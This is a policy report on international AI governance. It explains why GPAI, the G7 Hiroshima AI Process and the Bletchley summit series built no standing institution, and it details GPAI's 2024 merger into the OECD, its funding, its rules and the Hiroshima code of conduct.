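# Why the OECD, G7 and Bletchley AI initiatives built no standing international institution

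## What is a standing institution, and what are the three initiatives?

Between 2018 and 2023, Western governments launched three international efforts to coordinate policy on artificial intelligence (AI). The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) brought governments and experts together in working groups. The Group of Seven (G7) industrial democracies ran the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The AI summit series began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England, where the attending governments agreed a joint declaration. None of the three became an international organisation with a treaty, a secretariat, compulsory dues and a headquarters of its own.

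China's government, by contrast, proposed a global AI cooperation organisation on 26 July 2025, the state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) described WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation with its headquarters in Shanghai. At least seven more governments, including Brunei, Togo, Iran and Vietnam, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University (2026).

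The word "institution" can mean anything from an annual meeting to the United Nations. In this report, a standing institution is a body that keeps working between meetings, with its own staff, money and continuing tasks. A treaty-based organisation is an international organisation that states create through an agreement binding on those that join. Many bodies are both, but a body can be one without being the other, and much of the argument about the three Western-led efforts depends on this difference.

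### The OECD and its AI Principles

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a standing institution as well as the source of one of the three initiatives. Its 38 members, mostly wealthy countries, use it to compare policies, collect statistics and agree common standards on subjects from tax to education. Twenty governments signed its founding treaty, the *Convention on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development* (1960), to replace an older body that had worked on Europe's economic recovery. A Council of all the members takes the decisions, normally by mutual agreement, and more than 300 committees and other expert bodies do the detailed work. The OECD has its headquarters in Paris and employs more than 3,500 people in its Secretariat.

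The OECD began policy work on AI in 2016 with a forum on the technology's future, and held an international conference on AI in 2017. In May 2018 its digital policy committee agreed to form an expert group to draft principles for trustworthy AI. The group, which had more than 50 experts from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society, met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee approved a draft in March, and on 22 May 2019 the OECD Council, meeting at ministerial level, adopted the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

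The OECD AI Principles are the core of that document. Five of them apply to everyone who builds or runs AI systems:

- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being;
- respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values;
- transparency and explainability;
- robustness, security and safety;
- accountability.

Five further recommendations for governments cover research funding, the digital infrastructure for AI, regulation, skills and jobs, and international cooperation. The wording is general. Under the transparency principle, for example, people harmed by an AI system should get information that lets them challenge its output, but the explanation is expected to be plain and easy to understand only "where feasible and useful". The principle sets no deadline, format or penalty.

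The Principles spread beyond the OECD's membership. In June 2019 the leaders of the G20, which includes China and Russia, welcomed AI principles drawn from the OECD text. By the 2024 update, 47 jurisdictions, including the European Union, had endorsed the Principles, according to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*.

The OECD has also kept the text up to date. The Council rewrote the definition of an AI system in November 2023, partly to make clear that it covers systems that generate content. In May 2024 ministers made wider changes, including a new provision that people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. The OECD had already opened an online observatory of national AI policies and a network of experts in February 2020, and its digital policy committee created a working party on AI governance in 2022. The committee must report to the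 Council on how well the Principles are working, with the next report due within five years of the latest revision. The Principles are not binding, but a non-binding text can still have a body responsible for maintaining it.

### The legal terms

The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* sets out four conditions for a **treaty** in the broad sense that international lawyers use. The parties must intend to create legal rights and duties. They must be states, or international organisations with the power to make treaties. The commitment must be in writing, and international law must govern it. The title does not matter. Governments often choose the word "declaration" because they do not mean to bind themselves, as with the Rio Declaration of 1992, but the Joint Declaration of 1984 between Britain and China on Hong Kong is a treaty. So the words "declaration" and "agreement"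 in the titles of the Bletchley and Shanghai texts do not settle their legal status.

**Entry into force** is the moment a signed treaty begins to bind its parties, usually after a set number of ratifications. Ratification is the formal act by which a state consents to be bound, and the interval after signature gives governments time to get approval at home. Where a treaty requires ratification, a state that has only signed has the much lighter duty to refrain, in good faith, from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. For example, governments signed the OECD's own convention on 14 December 1960 and agreed that it would take effect on 30 September 1961 if at least fifteen of them had ratified it by then. Seventeen had, so it took effect on that date, and Italy, the Netherlands and Luxembourg ratified it shortly afterwards.

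Nine and a half months is quick for a treaty to enter into force. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which contains the general rules on how treaties take effect, dates from 1969 but entered into force only in January 1980. Other treaties bind on signature alone. Whether the WAICO agreement is in force depends on its own clauses, so the ceremony in Shanghai does not by itself show that it is.

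**Legal personality** is a body's capacity to sign contracts, hire staff and own property in its own name. For example, under the *Agreement on the Privileges and Immunities of the International Criminal Court*, the court can make contracts, buy and sell property and take part in legal proceedings. A body without this capacity needs someone else to sign its lease and employ its staff. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, made legal personality part of its definition of an international organisation in its *Draft Articles on Responsibility of International Organizations*. The definition doesn't require a founding treaty, since it covers organisations founded by a treaty "or other instrument governed by international law".

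A **secretariat** is the permanent staff that prepares and carries out the decisions of an international body. The OECD's Secretariat works for the organisation as a whole, and Article 11 of the OECD Convention bars its staff from seeking or taking instructions from any government. A **hosted secretariat** belongs legally to another organisation, which provides its staff, rules and premises. The OECD has long had similar arrangements. The secretariats it lists as part of the wider OECD include those of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, and the International Transport Forum, a body of 69 countries that the OECD calls "administratively integrated with the OECD, yet politically autonomous".

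An **assessed contribution** is a payment that members must make. A **voluntary contribution** is money that a government chooses to give, often for one project, and can decline to give the next year. The OECD takes both kinds, and its Council sets the assessed amounts after counting the organisation's other resources, according to the OECD's *Financial statements*. The OECD's *Member countries budget contributions* puts the core budget for 2024 at EUR 229.9 million. Members share part of the cost equally and part according to the size of their economies. In 2023 the United States paid 18.3% of the core budget, Japan 8.5% and Iceland 0.6%. Applied to the 2024 budget, those shares would come to about EUR 42 million for the United States and EUR 1.4 million for Iceland.

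**Soft law** means written commitments, such as declarations and codes of conduct, that are not legally binding. The OECD's AI Principles are soft law because the OECD Council adopted them as a recommendation, which carries only a political commitment and an expectation that governments will do their best to follow it. The Council can also adopt decisions, which bind every member that does not abstain.

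### Six tests for a body

These terms give a checklist of six points against which one can hold any of the AI bodies.

1. **A founding treaty in force.** States have agreed in binding form to create the body, and enough of them have completed the steps that make the agreement take effect.
2. **Legal personality.** The body can sign, hire, own and sue in its own name.
3. **Its own staff.** The employees work for the body itself. Staff on loan from a government or from a host organisation do not count.
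4. **Compulsory dues.** Members owe the body money each year, whatever they think of its current projects.
5. **A seat under a host-country agreement.** The body has a permanent address, and a legal arrangement with the state where it sits covers such matters as premises, taxes and immunity from local courts.
6. **A continuing task between meetings.** Somebody has work to do for the body in the months when no minister is in the room.

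The OECD easily passes, though the fifth point needs some explanation. Article 18 of the convention puts the headquarters in Paris. On the day they signed the convention in 1960, the founding governments also signed a supplementary protocol that covers the OECD's legal capacity and immunities country by country. In France and the other countries that had founded its European predecessor, the OECD took over that body's legal position. Canada was to make its own agreement with the OECD. In the United States, the OECD's immunities came from a domestic statute and an executive order of 1950.

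Of the six points, the treaty, the legal personality and the seat describe a body's legal form, while the staff and the continuing task show whether work goes on. A new organisation may have a treaty and a seat before it has any employees, and an informal group may work for years from a borrowed office. Dues are harder to classify, because a body can run on voluntary contributions, but compulsory payments make it less dependent on any one government's willingness to give.

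Some cases are hard to classify. GPAI, for instance, has annual dues. Its membership conditions set them at EUR 20,000, and the OECD's 2026 fee schedule lists EUR 20,500 for countries that take part as "Associates". But the fee appears in that schedule alongside the charges for other OECD bodies. A government that pays it is paying to take part in an OECD activity rather than funding a separate organisation. The tests for dues and staff therefore have to cover whose budget the dues go into and whose payroll the staff are on.

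### The three initiatives

GPAI is the oldest of the three. It grew out of a Canadian and French plan for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence, which was public by December 2018. Fifteen founding members launched it in 2020: the European Union and fourteen countries, of which only India and Singapore were outside the OECD. It was a partnership between member governments and a large community of experts, with expert centres in Montreal, Paris and later Tokyo. Since July 2024 it has been an "integrated partnership", which the OECD Secretariat runs under the GPAI name. It now has 46 member countries plus the European Union, according to the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*. The countries are all 38 OECD members and Argentina, Brazil, India, Malta, Saudi Arabia, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore.

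The Hiroshima AI Process began in 2023, when Japan held the G7 presidency. The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. It is itself an informal group with no founding treaty or permanent staff, and its presidency rotates among the member governments each year. The Hiroshima process produced soft law, chiefly the voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Organisations that follow the code can report how they apply it through a questionnaire, the reporting framework, which the OECD runs.

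The United Kingdom started the AI summit series in November 2023, when it hosted governments, AI companies and researchers at Bletchley Park. The governments, including China's, signed the Bletchley Declaration. Each summit has its own host, who supplies the organisers, the venue and much of the agenda. India hosted the February 2026 summit in New Delhi.

The table below places the three efforts among the main events from 2016 to 2026.

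| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2016 | The OECD begins policy work on AI |
| December 2018 | Canada and France pursue an International Panel on AI, the forerunner of GPAI |
| May 2019 | The OECD Council adopts the AI Principles |
| June 2019 | G20 leaders welcome principles drawn from the OECD text |
| 2020 | Fifteen founding members launch GPAI |
| 2023 | The G7 starts the Hiroshima AI Process |
| November 2023 | The United Kingdom hosts the first AI summit at Bletchley Park |
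| May 2024 | OECD ministers revise the AI Principles |
| July 2024 | GPAI merges with the OECD's AI work |
| July 2025 | China proposes a global AI cooperation organisation |
| August 2025 | The UN General Assembly creates a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI |
| February 2026 | India hosts the AI summit in New Delhi, and GPAI's Council meets alongside it |
| July 2026 | Representatives of 29 countries sign the WAICO agreement in Shanghai |

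### How far "OECD-anchored" fits

GPAI is now anchored in the OECD, though not all three initiatives are. A country that wants to join GPAI must adhere to the OECD's AI Principles, show that it promotes responsible AI and can nominate experts, and pay the annual fee. Existing members decide by consensus whether to admit it. The country then completes its membership by exchanging letters with the OECD, which has the legal personality needed to be a party to the exchange. GPAI members can also join other AI organizations. Brazil and Serbia, for example, were among the founding signatories in Shanghai, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*.

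The label partly fits the Hiroshima process. The G7 governments started it and set its political direction, but they rely on the OECD for the monitoring, which needs year-round staff. In both cases, governments didn't have to found a new organisation because they already had one with permanent staff.

The label is mostly misleading for the Bletchley series. Many of the participating governments are OECD members, and GPAI's Council met alongside the New Delhi summit, but the United Kingdom called the first summit on its own initiative and invited a much wider group. China belongs to neither the OECD nor GPAI, so a process meant to keep China involved would have had trouble handing its follow-up to an organisation in which China has no vote.

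## Why did GPAI end up inside the OECD?

Canada and France proposed GPAI in 2018 as a new body rather than an OECD programme, and as late as May 2019 a Canadian draft gave it an independent secretariat. The OECD hosted the secretariat from GPAI's start in 2020. In July 2024 it took in the whole partnership, after GPAI's members had failed to agree on new hosting terms.

### From a panel to a partnership

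Canadian prime minister Justin Trudeau and French president Emmanuel Macron announced the plan on 7 June 2018, shortly before Canada hosted the G7 summit. In December, Trudeau presented a mandate for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. Under the mandate, which his office published, the panel would do analysis "in order to guide AI policy development" and write reports and assessments at its members' request. According to WIRED's *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI*, the panel was modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research for governments.

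Canada and France published more of the panel's design in May 2019. The Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019) described the panel as "an organization dedicated to artificial intelligence" and promised a launch at the G7 summit in Biarritz that August. A draft fact sheet, the Government of Canada's *International Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), placed an annual high-level meeting at the top, with a steering committee (states, companies, scientists and civil society), a yearly plenary of experts, and working groups below it. An "independent Secretariat" would handle administration and relations with other international bodies.

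The French government's version of the sheet, *International Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, mentions only "a Secretariat", so the founders may not have settled how independent the secretariat should be. The Canadian sheet does not mention a treaty, dues or legal personality. Even the most ambitious version of the plan described a body with its own staff but no evident legal basis for employing them.

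Support came more slowly than the founders had hoped. The G7's *Chair's Summary* of the digital ministers' meeting in Paris on 15 May 2019 records that Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom, New Zealand, India and the European Union expressed interest in the panel. The United States attended but is not listed. The panel was not launched at the Biarritz summit that followed. In the *Biarritz Strategy for an Open, Free and Secure Digital Transformation* (2019), the G7 leaders did no more than "acknowledge" the initiative, by then called the Global Partnership on AI. They also welcomed the OECD's willingness to support the G7's work on AI.

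By October the plan no longer included an independent secretariat. Macron announced that month that GPAI would have two centres of expertise, in Montreal and Paris, and a secretariat hosted at the OECD, according to FCC Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*. G7 technology ministers launched GPAI at an online meeting on 28 May 2020, and all fifteen founding members issued GPAI's *Joint Statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) on 15 June.

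Canada held the G7 presidency in 2018 and France held it in 2019, as the two countries stated in a later joint declaration on the Government of Canada's website. Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI* (2024), a detailed analysis of GPAI's history by former OECD director Andrew Wyckoff, dates the presidencies a year too early, to 2017 and 2018.

### What the United States asked for

The United States was the last G7 member to join GPAI. The Trump administration had argued that the plan's focus on regulation would hamper American innovation, as Inquirer Technology's *US joins G7 artificial intelligence group to counter China* (2020) reported. It was also concerned that the new group would conflict with the OECD's framework for AI, according to Bloomberg (2020).

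The American conditions followed from these objections. Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, told the Associated Press that the United States had worked hard to make clear that GPAI "would not be a standard-setting or policy-making body". He was describing his own success as a negotiator, but the documents support his account. The December 2018 mandate included guiding policy development, while GPAI's later rules exclude developing high-level policy.

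The United States also wanted GPAI tied to the OECD. Wyckoff wrote that Washington supported placing the secretariat there and suggested basing GPAI on the OECD AI Principles. Officials involved in the talks gave a similar account on the website of ITIF (2020), an American technology think tank, writing that the United States decided to join only in the spring of 2020, once it was clear that the OECD would host the secretariat. Macron had announced this arrangement in October 2019, so it cannot have been a reward for American membership. American pressure during 2019 may still have contributed to the decision.

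The same caution applies to the name change. Brookings attributes it to American membership, saying that the Trump administration wanted no association with the climate panel. But the G7 leaders were already using the new name in August 2019, nine months before the United States joined, and in September the Government of Canada (2019) described GPAI as "formerly known as" the International Panel. If the United States did prompt the change, it did so before becoming a member.

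The United States joined GPAI largely because of China. Kratsios wanted shared democratic principles to counter what he saw as China's misuse of technology, and he complained that Chinese companies were trying to shape UN standards on facial recognition. Robert Atkinson, president of ITIF, thought the United States simply preferred to influence GPAI from the inside.

The OECD presented the hosting as a way to link technical discussion of AI with international policy work. The founders made considerable concessions. Before its first plenary, GPAI had lost both its policy role and a secretariat of its own.

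### The rules

GPAI's ministers approved its revised *Terms of Reference* (2022) in Tokyo on 22 November. Under these terms, membership carried no legally binding rights or obligations in domestic or international law, and a member could leave at any time by sending a letter. GPAI was to work on the application of AI and on putting the OECD's principles into practice, "rather than on developing high-level AI norms or policy". Its work could not cover national defence.

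A Council of all the members held final authority. Ministers met once a year, and officials met three times a year as the Executive Council. Members voted only if one of them objected to a proposal, and a two-thirds majority was then normally enough to pass it. If all 29 members voted, 20 could overrule the other nine. The same majority could admit a new country or expel an existing member. A single government could block only a significant outside collaboration on a project, such as one that brought in money.

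Experts did GPAI's substantive work, but GPAI did not pay them. Each member could nominate up to three experts, other people could nominate themselves, and the total could not exceed six times the number of members. GPAI (2021) said in its FAQ that the role took about six to eight hours a month and that the group numbered 100 to 150 people. With 150 experts, that is 10,800 to 14,400 hours a year, or roughly the work of six to eight full-time employees.

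The experts chose the co-chairs of their working groups and proposed projects, which the Executive Council approved each year. The experts took sole responsibility for the resulting reports. Every publication had to carry a disclaimer that GPAI was a separate entity from the OECD.

Two sets of offices supported GPAI. The secretariat at the OECD served the governments. It prepared meetings, kept the budget, managed communications and corresponded with applicants. The rules kept it out of "any technical or substantive aspects" of the experts' work.

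GPAI's expert support centre in Montreal, a non-profit called CEIMIA, supported the working groups on responsible AI and data governance. The Paris centre, at the French computer science institute Inria, supported the groups on the future of work and on innovation and commercialisation. A third centre, at the Japanese research institute NICT in Tokyo, joined later and works mainly on generative AI. Each host country paid for its own centre.

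As a result, the members jointly paid for a staff that could not work on AI itself, while the professional staff who supported that work belonged to centres in Canada, France and eventually Japan. A government without a centre paid its share and got well-organised meetings, but had no analysts it could ask for a paper.

### The money

Members were expected to fund the secretariat in equal shares, but the payments were formally voluntary and the Executive Council could grant exceptions. By 2024 a share was EUR 54,000 a year, so the secretariat had at most EUR 1,566,000 a year, even if all 29 members paid in full.

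In the Brookings article, Wyckoff estimates that a new international body needs much more, at least USD 5 million to 7 million a year, guaranteed for five years. At USD 1.08 to the euro, roughly the rate in 2024, that is EUR 4.6 million to 6.5 million. GPAI's 29 members would have had to pay between EUR 160,000 and EUR 223,000 each, three to four times what they did pay. Wyckoff shows no calculation for his estimate, so it is best read as an experienced official's rule of thumb.

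The gap is also smaller than it looks, because the EUR 1.6 million paid only for the secretariat. Canada had committed up to C$15 million over five years, according to Science|Business' *Global artificial intelligence research council launches*. That is up to C$3 million (about EUR 2 million) a year, more than all the members' secretariat shares combined. With French and Japanese spending added, GPAI as a whole may have come close to Wyckoff's minimum. The members jointly controlled only the smaller part of this money, and even that depended on each government's willingness to pay again the next year.

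Since the merger, the OECD's core budget for AI work has covered most of the cost. The 38 OECD members pay through their ordinary assessed contributions and owe no separate GPAI fee. The eight countries outside the OECD each pay a fee of EUR 20,000, which is 63% less than the old share. These fees total EUR 160,000, about 0.07% of the OECD's core budget for 2024 and perhaps enough to pay one or two officials.

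### The failed memorandum

Until the end of 2023, the OECD hosted GPAI's secretariat under a memorandum of understanding with Canada and France. Neither GPAI itself nor its other members were parties to it. In 2023 the members negotiated a new memorandum but could not agree on one. GPAI (2024) reported this in a concept note on its future but gave no reason. The members then backed a six-month extension, to 30 June 2024, to allow time to find a lasting arrangement.

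A working group that began with 18 members met five times between January and May 2024. On 7 March it put two options to the Executive Council. GPAI could keep its governance structure and move the secretariat out of the OECD, or form a joint partnership with the OECD under the GPAI name. The Executive Council chose the joint partnership the same day.

The merger required much less than an outside secretariat, which would have needed a new host or a new legal entity, an employer for its staff and an agreement on who would pay. The members had just spent a year failing to agree on easier terms with an existing host, and they had less than four months left. According to the concept note, OECD rules would govern the merger's financing, so there was no need for a memorandum or any other new agreement "solely for funding purposes". This suggests, but does not prove, that money had been one of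 the obstacles in 2023.

The details took until late June to settle. On 4 June the Executive Council approved the proposal on condition that the drafters clarify the role of the expert support centres. One member then asked for clearer language on equal treatment and budget oversight. Macron and Trudeau discussed GPAI privately during the G7 summit in Italy that month, according to Science|Business' *Two global AI initiatives merge, aim to involve more developing countries* (2024). On 26 June, with the hosting arrangement due to expire at the end of the month, the Executive Council settled the text and gave ministers until 28 June to comment, with silence counting as approval.

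Ministers announced the "integrated partnership" in New Delhi on 3 July. Canada and France publicly supported it. Audrey Plonk, a deputy director at the OECD, told Science|Business that the merger gave the work "an institutional home" and that lower costs would make it easier for developing countries to join.

### What the merger changed

After funding, the most important change was in how members make decisions. A Plenary of all the members, which meets at least twice a year, now adopts the work programme, approves publications and admits new countries. It acts by consensus, so any one member can block a decision, whereas before the merger nine of the 29 members could object and still be outvoted.

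The members also promised each other an "equal footing", whether or not they belong to the OECD. India and Senegal have the same rights in the Plenary as the United States and Japan, and the OECD committed to opening secretariat jobs to nationals of every GPAI member. GPAI also approves its own budget, but that budget is part of the overall OECD budget, which OECD members adopt and on which the eight GPAI members outside the OECD have no vote.

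Before the merger, the OECD ran separate secretariats for GPAI and its own AI programme, with two expert networks working on overlapping subjects. A single secretariat now serves both and drafts reports in consultation with the experts, so the old ban on the secretariat doing substantive work no longer applies.

The merger had mixed results for GPAI's experts. Their community has grown to more than 500 people, and the co-chairs of their working groups attend the Plenary, but only as observers. The experts have also lost formal power. In 2021, the Steering Committee that drew up GPAI's work plans had six non-government representatives and five from governments. The 2022 rules gave each side six seats and moved some of the committee's powers to the Executive Council. The Steering Group that replaced the committee in 2024 makes no decisions. Governments must now approve a report by consensus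 before it can carry the GPAI name, whereas under the old rules the experts who led a project approved its report themselves.

The three centres kept their government funding, and each received a seat on the Steering Group. They can run projects outside the official programme under a separate "affiliated" brand, as long as they first inform the members, who have three weeks to comment. GPAI's budget does not fund these projects.

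### What GPAI has done since

The Montreal centre has put most of its effort into the affiliated projects. CEIMIA's *Rapport d'activités* (2025), its annual report, divides the partnership's work into consensus policy work under OECD coordination and more exploratory practical projects that the three centres run together. The centres signed a memorandum among themselves after a workshop in Paris in May 2024, while the merger talks were still going on.

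The workshops bring governments and experts together for two days to design projects. The Paris workshop had about 120 participants from 24 countries and produced ten project ideas. The next, in Tokyo in May 2025, had 140 participants from 36 countries. CEIMIA, the Montreal centre, announced another in *Innovation Workshop Associated with the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026). So part of the old GPAI has continued with little change, although governments no longer treat its results as GPAI's own unless the Plenary adopts them.

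The official track was on show in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, when the GPAI Council met alongside India's AI summit. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, and South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyunghoon, chaired the meeting together. In its account, GPAI (2026) welcomed Malta and Saudi Arabia as new members and listed current work:

- wider tracking of national AI policies, with live data on computing capacity and investment;
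- improvements to the reporting framework for the Hiroshima code of conduct;
- analysis of AI agents and other new developments;
- more open-source tools for the OECD's online catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI;
- a policy toolkit for governments, including governments outside GPAI;
- a study of AI in agriculture and other sectors.

GPAI has a real programme of work, but much of it consists of databases and analysis that the OECD had reason to produce anyway, and it is hard to say how much exists because of GPAI. GPAI's clearest contribution is to give eight countries outside the OECD an equal say over the work.

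The 2026 New Delhi meeting ended with a summary by the two co-chairs and no declaration. The OECD's *GPAI Declarations* lists four declarations by the Council: Tokyo in November 2022, New Delhi in December 2023 and July 2024, and Belgrade in December 2024. There has been none since. The 2024 concept note envisaged the Council adopting "a statement or declaration" at each annual meeting. A chairs' summary is weaker because the chairs issue it on their own responsibility, without needing the other members to agree on the wording. It is unclear whether the members tried and failed to agree on a declaration or never planned one, but the consensus rule would have made one harder to get. The technical work has continued without a new declaration.

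### How well does the Brookings diagnosis hold up?

Wyckoff blames GPAI's difficulties on its structure, budget and mission, and he expects the merger to fix all three. He was well placed to know, but he was also an interested party, because GPAI merged with the programme he used to run. He directed the OECD's work on science, technology and innovation from July 2009 to July 2023, according to his CV (Brookings' *Andrew W. Wyckoff*, 2023). In that job he oversaw the development of the OECD's working party on AI, according to his profile (Brookings' *Andrew Wyckoff*).

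He also co-wrote *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025), which argues that governments should cooperate on AI through a network of overlapping bodies rather than consolidating them. That makes him less likely than most to conclude that GPAI needed more independence.

His point about the mission is the best supported. He writes that experts joined GPAI expecting to make policy recommendations, while the United States and some large European countries insisted that it should only help to carry out policies that governments had made elsewhere. The public record was confusing and could mislead people on this point. The original mandate referred to guiding policy. According to Global Government Forum's *US abandons boycott of global AI partnership* (2020), the OECD had said that GPAI would "inform policy debates". The Associated Press described GPAI as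 a panel for setting ethical guidelines in the same report that included Kratsios's assurance that it would set no standards. Even the 2022 rules, which kept GPAI away from high-level policy, let its ministers issue recommendations.

Wyckoff is right that the budget was unstable, but he overstates one of the causes. He argues that having separate centres made funding very hard because it is "nearly impossible" for one government to give money to another's centre. CEIMIA, the Montreal centre, did receive money from foreign governments. It lists C$3.6 million from the United Kingdom for projects on data justice and data trusts and another C$2.1 million for an energy database, as well as C$1.5 million from Singapore for work on privacy technology. These total C$7.2 million, about 60% of the C$12.1 million in projects the centre has taken part in.

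As a non-profit, CEIMIA may have been easier for a foreign ministry to pay than a government department would have been. But all of this money was for particular projects, so a donor could pick one that suited it and leave the rest of GPAI unfunded. The centres could raise money abroad but could not turn it into the steady common budget that Wyckoff thinks such a body needs.

His account of the structure is more one-sided, because the 2022 rules gave members more control than it suggests. He writes that two countries oversaw all the substantive work and that other members came to feel little ownership of GPAI. But under the rules, all members sat on the Executive Council, which approved each year's projects and decided which centre supported which working group. Any member could propose a new centre, and Japan got one. The rules also invited the OECD to take part in every expert working group.

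Governments could plausibly have felt shut out despite their formal rights. The centres employed the people who organised the experts from day to day and ran the election of the experts' chair, and most members had no staff in comparable positions. But if governments did feel shut out, this would be as much because the members had never paid for common staff to do the substantive work as because of any Franco-Canadian design for control.

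Wyckoff also writes that GPAI produced few useful outputs and that the OECD "filled the vacuum". This was partly because the OECD's AI policy observatory and expert network were both older than GPAI. *AI at the OECD* (Wyckoff, 2019), a slide deck from June 2019, lists the observatory among the OECD's AI projects. Most GPAI members were also paying for both organisations.

The Montreal centre, CEIMIA, gives a very different account of GPAI's usefulness. It counts 87 project outputs since 2021, 35 of them in 2024–25, and reports that more than 60 organisations have tested or adopted its results. One project, Weave, publishes over two billion rows of electricity data from more than two million British homes, and people in over 40 countries have downloaded from it. CEIMIA depends on grants, so it has an incentive to count generously, and its totals include its own projects as well as GPAI's.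 Still, Weave is a practical tool with real users. The two accounts are easier to reconcile given who the outputs were for. Weave may be very useful to a grid researcher, but it offers nothing to a ministry that wants help with an AI law.

These troubles were easy to miss from outside. When GPAI had 29 members, an essay published by CIRSD, a think tank, called it perhaps the AI organisation with the strongest backing from states. Membership had nearly doubled in four years, which Wyckoff also counts as a success. But joining cost little and committed members to nothing, so the growth was weak evidence that they would pay for an independent body.

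GPAI's mission and funding seem to explain its move into the OECD better than its centres in Montreal and Paris do. The deal that brought in the United States left GPAI with practical projects that were useful but that no government urgently needed, so members contributed little. When the memorandum ran out, the OECD already had the staff, the budget and the rules, and nobody had put together an alternative.

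### GPAI against the six tests

The table shows how GPAI compares with the checklist for a standing institution before and after the merger. It includes only what belongs to GPAI itself, not what GPAI can use through the OECD.

| Test | 2020 to June 2024 | Since July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Founding treaty in force | No. The Terms of Reference created no legal obligations. | No. The partnership rests on a concept note, and new members exchange letters with the OECD. |
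| Legal personality | None evident. Canada, France and the OECD made the hosting agreement. | None evident. The OECD acts for it. |
| Its own staff | No. The OECD and the national centres were the employers. | No. The OECD and the national centres are still the employers. |
| Compulsory dues | No. Members paid equal shares voluntarily. | Partly. Eight countries owe a fixed fee, and OECD members pay through the OECD's budget. |
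| A seat under a host-country agreement | No. The secretariat used the OECD's premises. | No. The secretariat is part of the OECD. |
| A continuing task between meetings | Yes. | Yes. |

GPAI has only ever clearly passed the last test, and the merger improved its score only on dues. But the merger's practical effect was much bigger than the table suggests. The people who prepare GPAI's reports now work for an organisation with a treaty, legal personality and an assessed budget, and their jobs no longer depend on 29 governments each renewing a voluntary payment.

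GPAI is now a programme of the OECD, a standing institution, and has a wider membership than the OECD itself. Its members gave up some control over it by not building a separate institution. India, Brazil and the other six members from outside the OECD can object in the Plenary if the OECD's members decide to spend less on AI, but they have no vote on the OECD budget.

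## How does the Hiroshima AI Process work without staff of its own?

The G7, which started the Hiroshima AI Process, has no charter, secretariat or budget. The presidency passes to a different member each January, and that government sets the year's priorities, hosts the meetings and has its own civil servants prepare the texts. The next government often has other priorities and is not obliged to continue its predecessor's work.

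The Hiroshima process has no staff of its own, but it has lasted through four G7 presidencies because OECD and Japanese officials maintain it. The OECD officials run the system through which companies report on their AI practices, and the Japanese officials manage the Friends Group, a wider set of countries that support the process.

### From Japan to France

G7 leaders launched the process at their Hiroshima summit in May 2023, in response to the rapid spread of generative AI. On 30 October they issued guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. In December the G7's digital ministers combined these with principles for everyone who builds or uses AI, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a chronology by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an American non-profit. Japan took about seven months to get from the summit decision to the finished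 texts.

Japan's texts included no way to check whether companies followed them. Italy, which held the G7 presidency in 2024, kept the texts and set out to add one. At Trento in March, ministers promised "tools and mechanisms for monitoring" the code, and a G7 working group of national officials asked the OECD to design them. The UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) records that the OECD tested a draft questionnaire between July and September 2024 with 20 organisations from 10 countries. The organisations included AI developers, start-ups, research institutes and firms that sell AI auditing. The G7 finalised the questionnaire that December, according to *News & Updates* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

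Canada held the G7 presidency when the OECD opened the framework to companies in February 2025. It kept the process but made it less prominent. The leaders' statement on AI at Kananaskis in June focused on prosperity, and its main product was a roadmap to get businesses to adopt AI. The roadmap's section on trust was based on the Hiroshima texts. In December, ministers in Montréal noted "the interest in its continued uptake" and asked the OECD to make the published reports easier to understand.

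France, the 2026 president, hosted the launch of version 2.0 of the framework alongside a ministerial meeting in Paris on 28 May. It then turned to the security of the most advanced systems. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that G7 digital ministers discussed that subject online on 20 October and that the chair's statement included a high-level group of specialists as one option. Such a group could give the G7 more continuity on AI, though it would not by itself be a secretariat.

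### The code of conduct

The code consists of eleven actions that organisations take voluntarily. In short form, they are:

1. identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout an AI system's life;
2. watch for vulnerabilities and misuse after release;
3. report publicly on what systems can and cannot do;
4. share information, including on incidents, with other organisations;
5. adopt and disclose policies for governance and risk management;
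6. invest in security controls;
7. help users recognise AI-generated content, for example with watermarks;
8. do research on safety and on risks to society;
9. develop AI that addresses global challenges;
10. support international technical standards;
11. protect personal data and intellectual property in the data that go into AI systems.

Outsiders could check some of the actions more easily than others. The third and fifth should produce published documents. Almost any company with a health or education product could claim to meet the ninth, so it's hard to imagine a developer admitting that it had failed to.

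### One report from filing to publication

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, has filed under both versions of the framework, so its case shows how the system works.

Anthropic could file because it is based in an OECD member country. Organisations from GPAI member countries and from other jurisdictions that adhere to the OECD's AI Principles are also eligible. Organisations that only deploy advanced AI, without building their own models, may report too.

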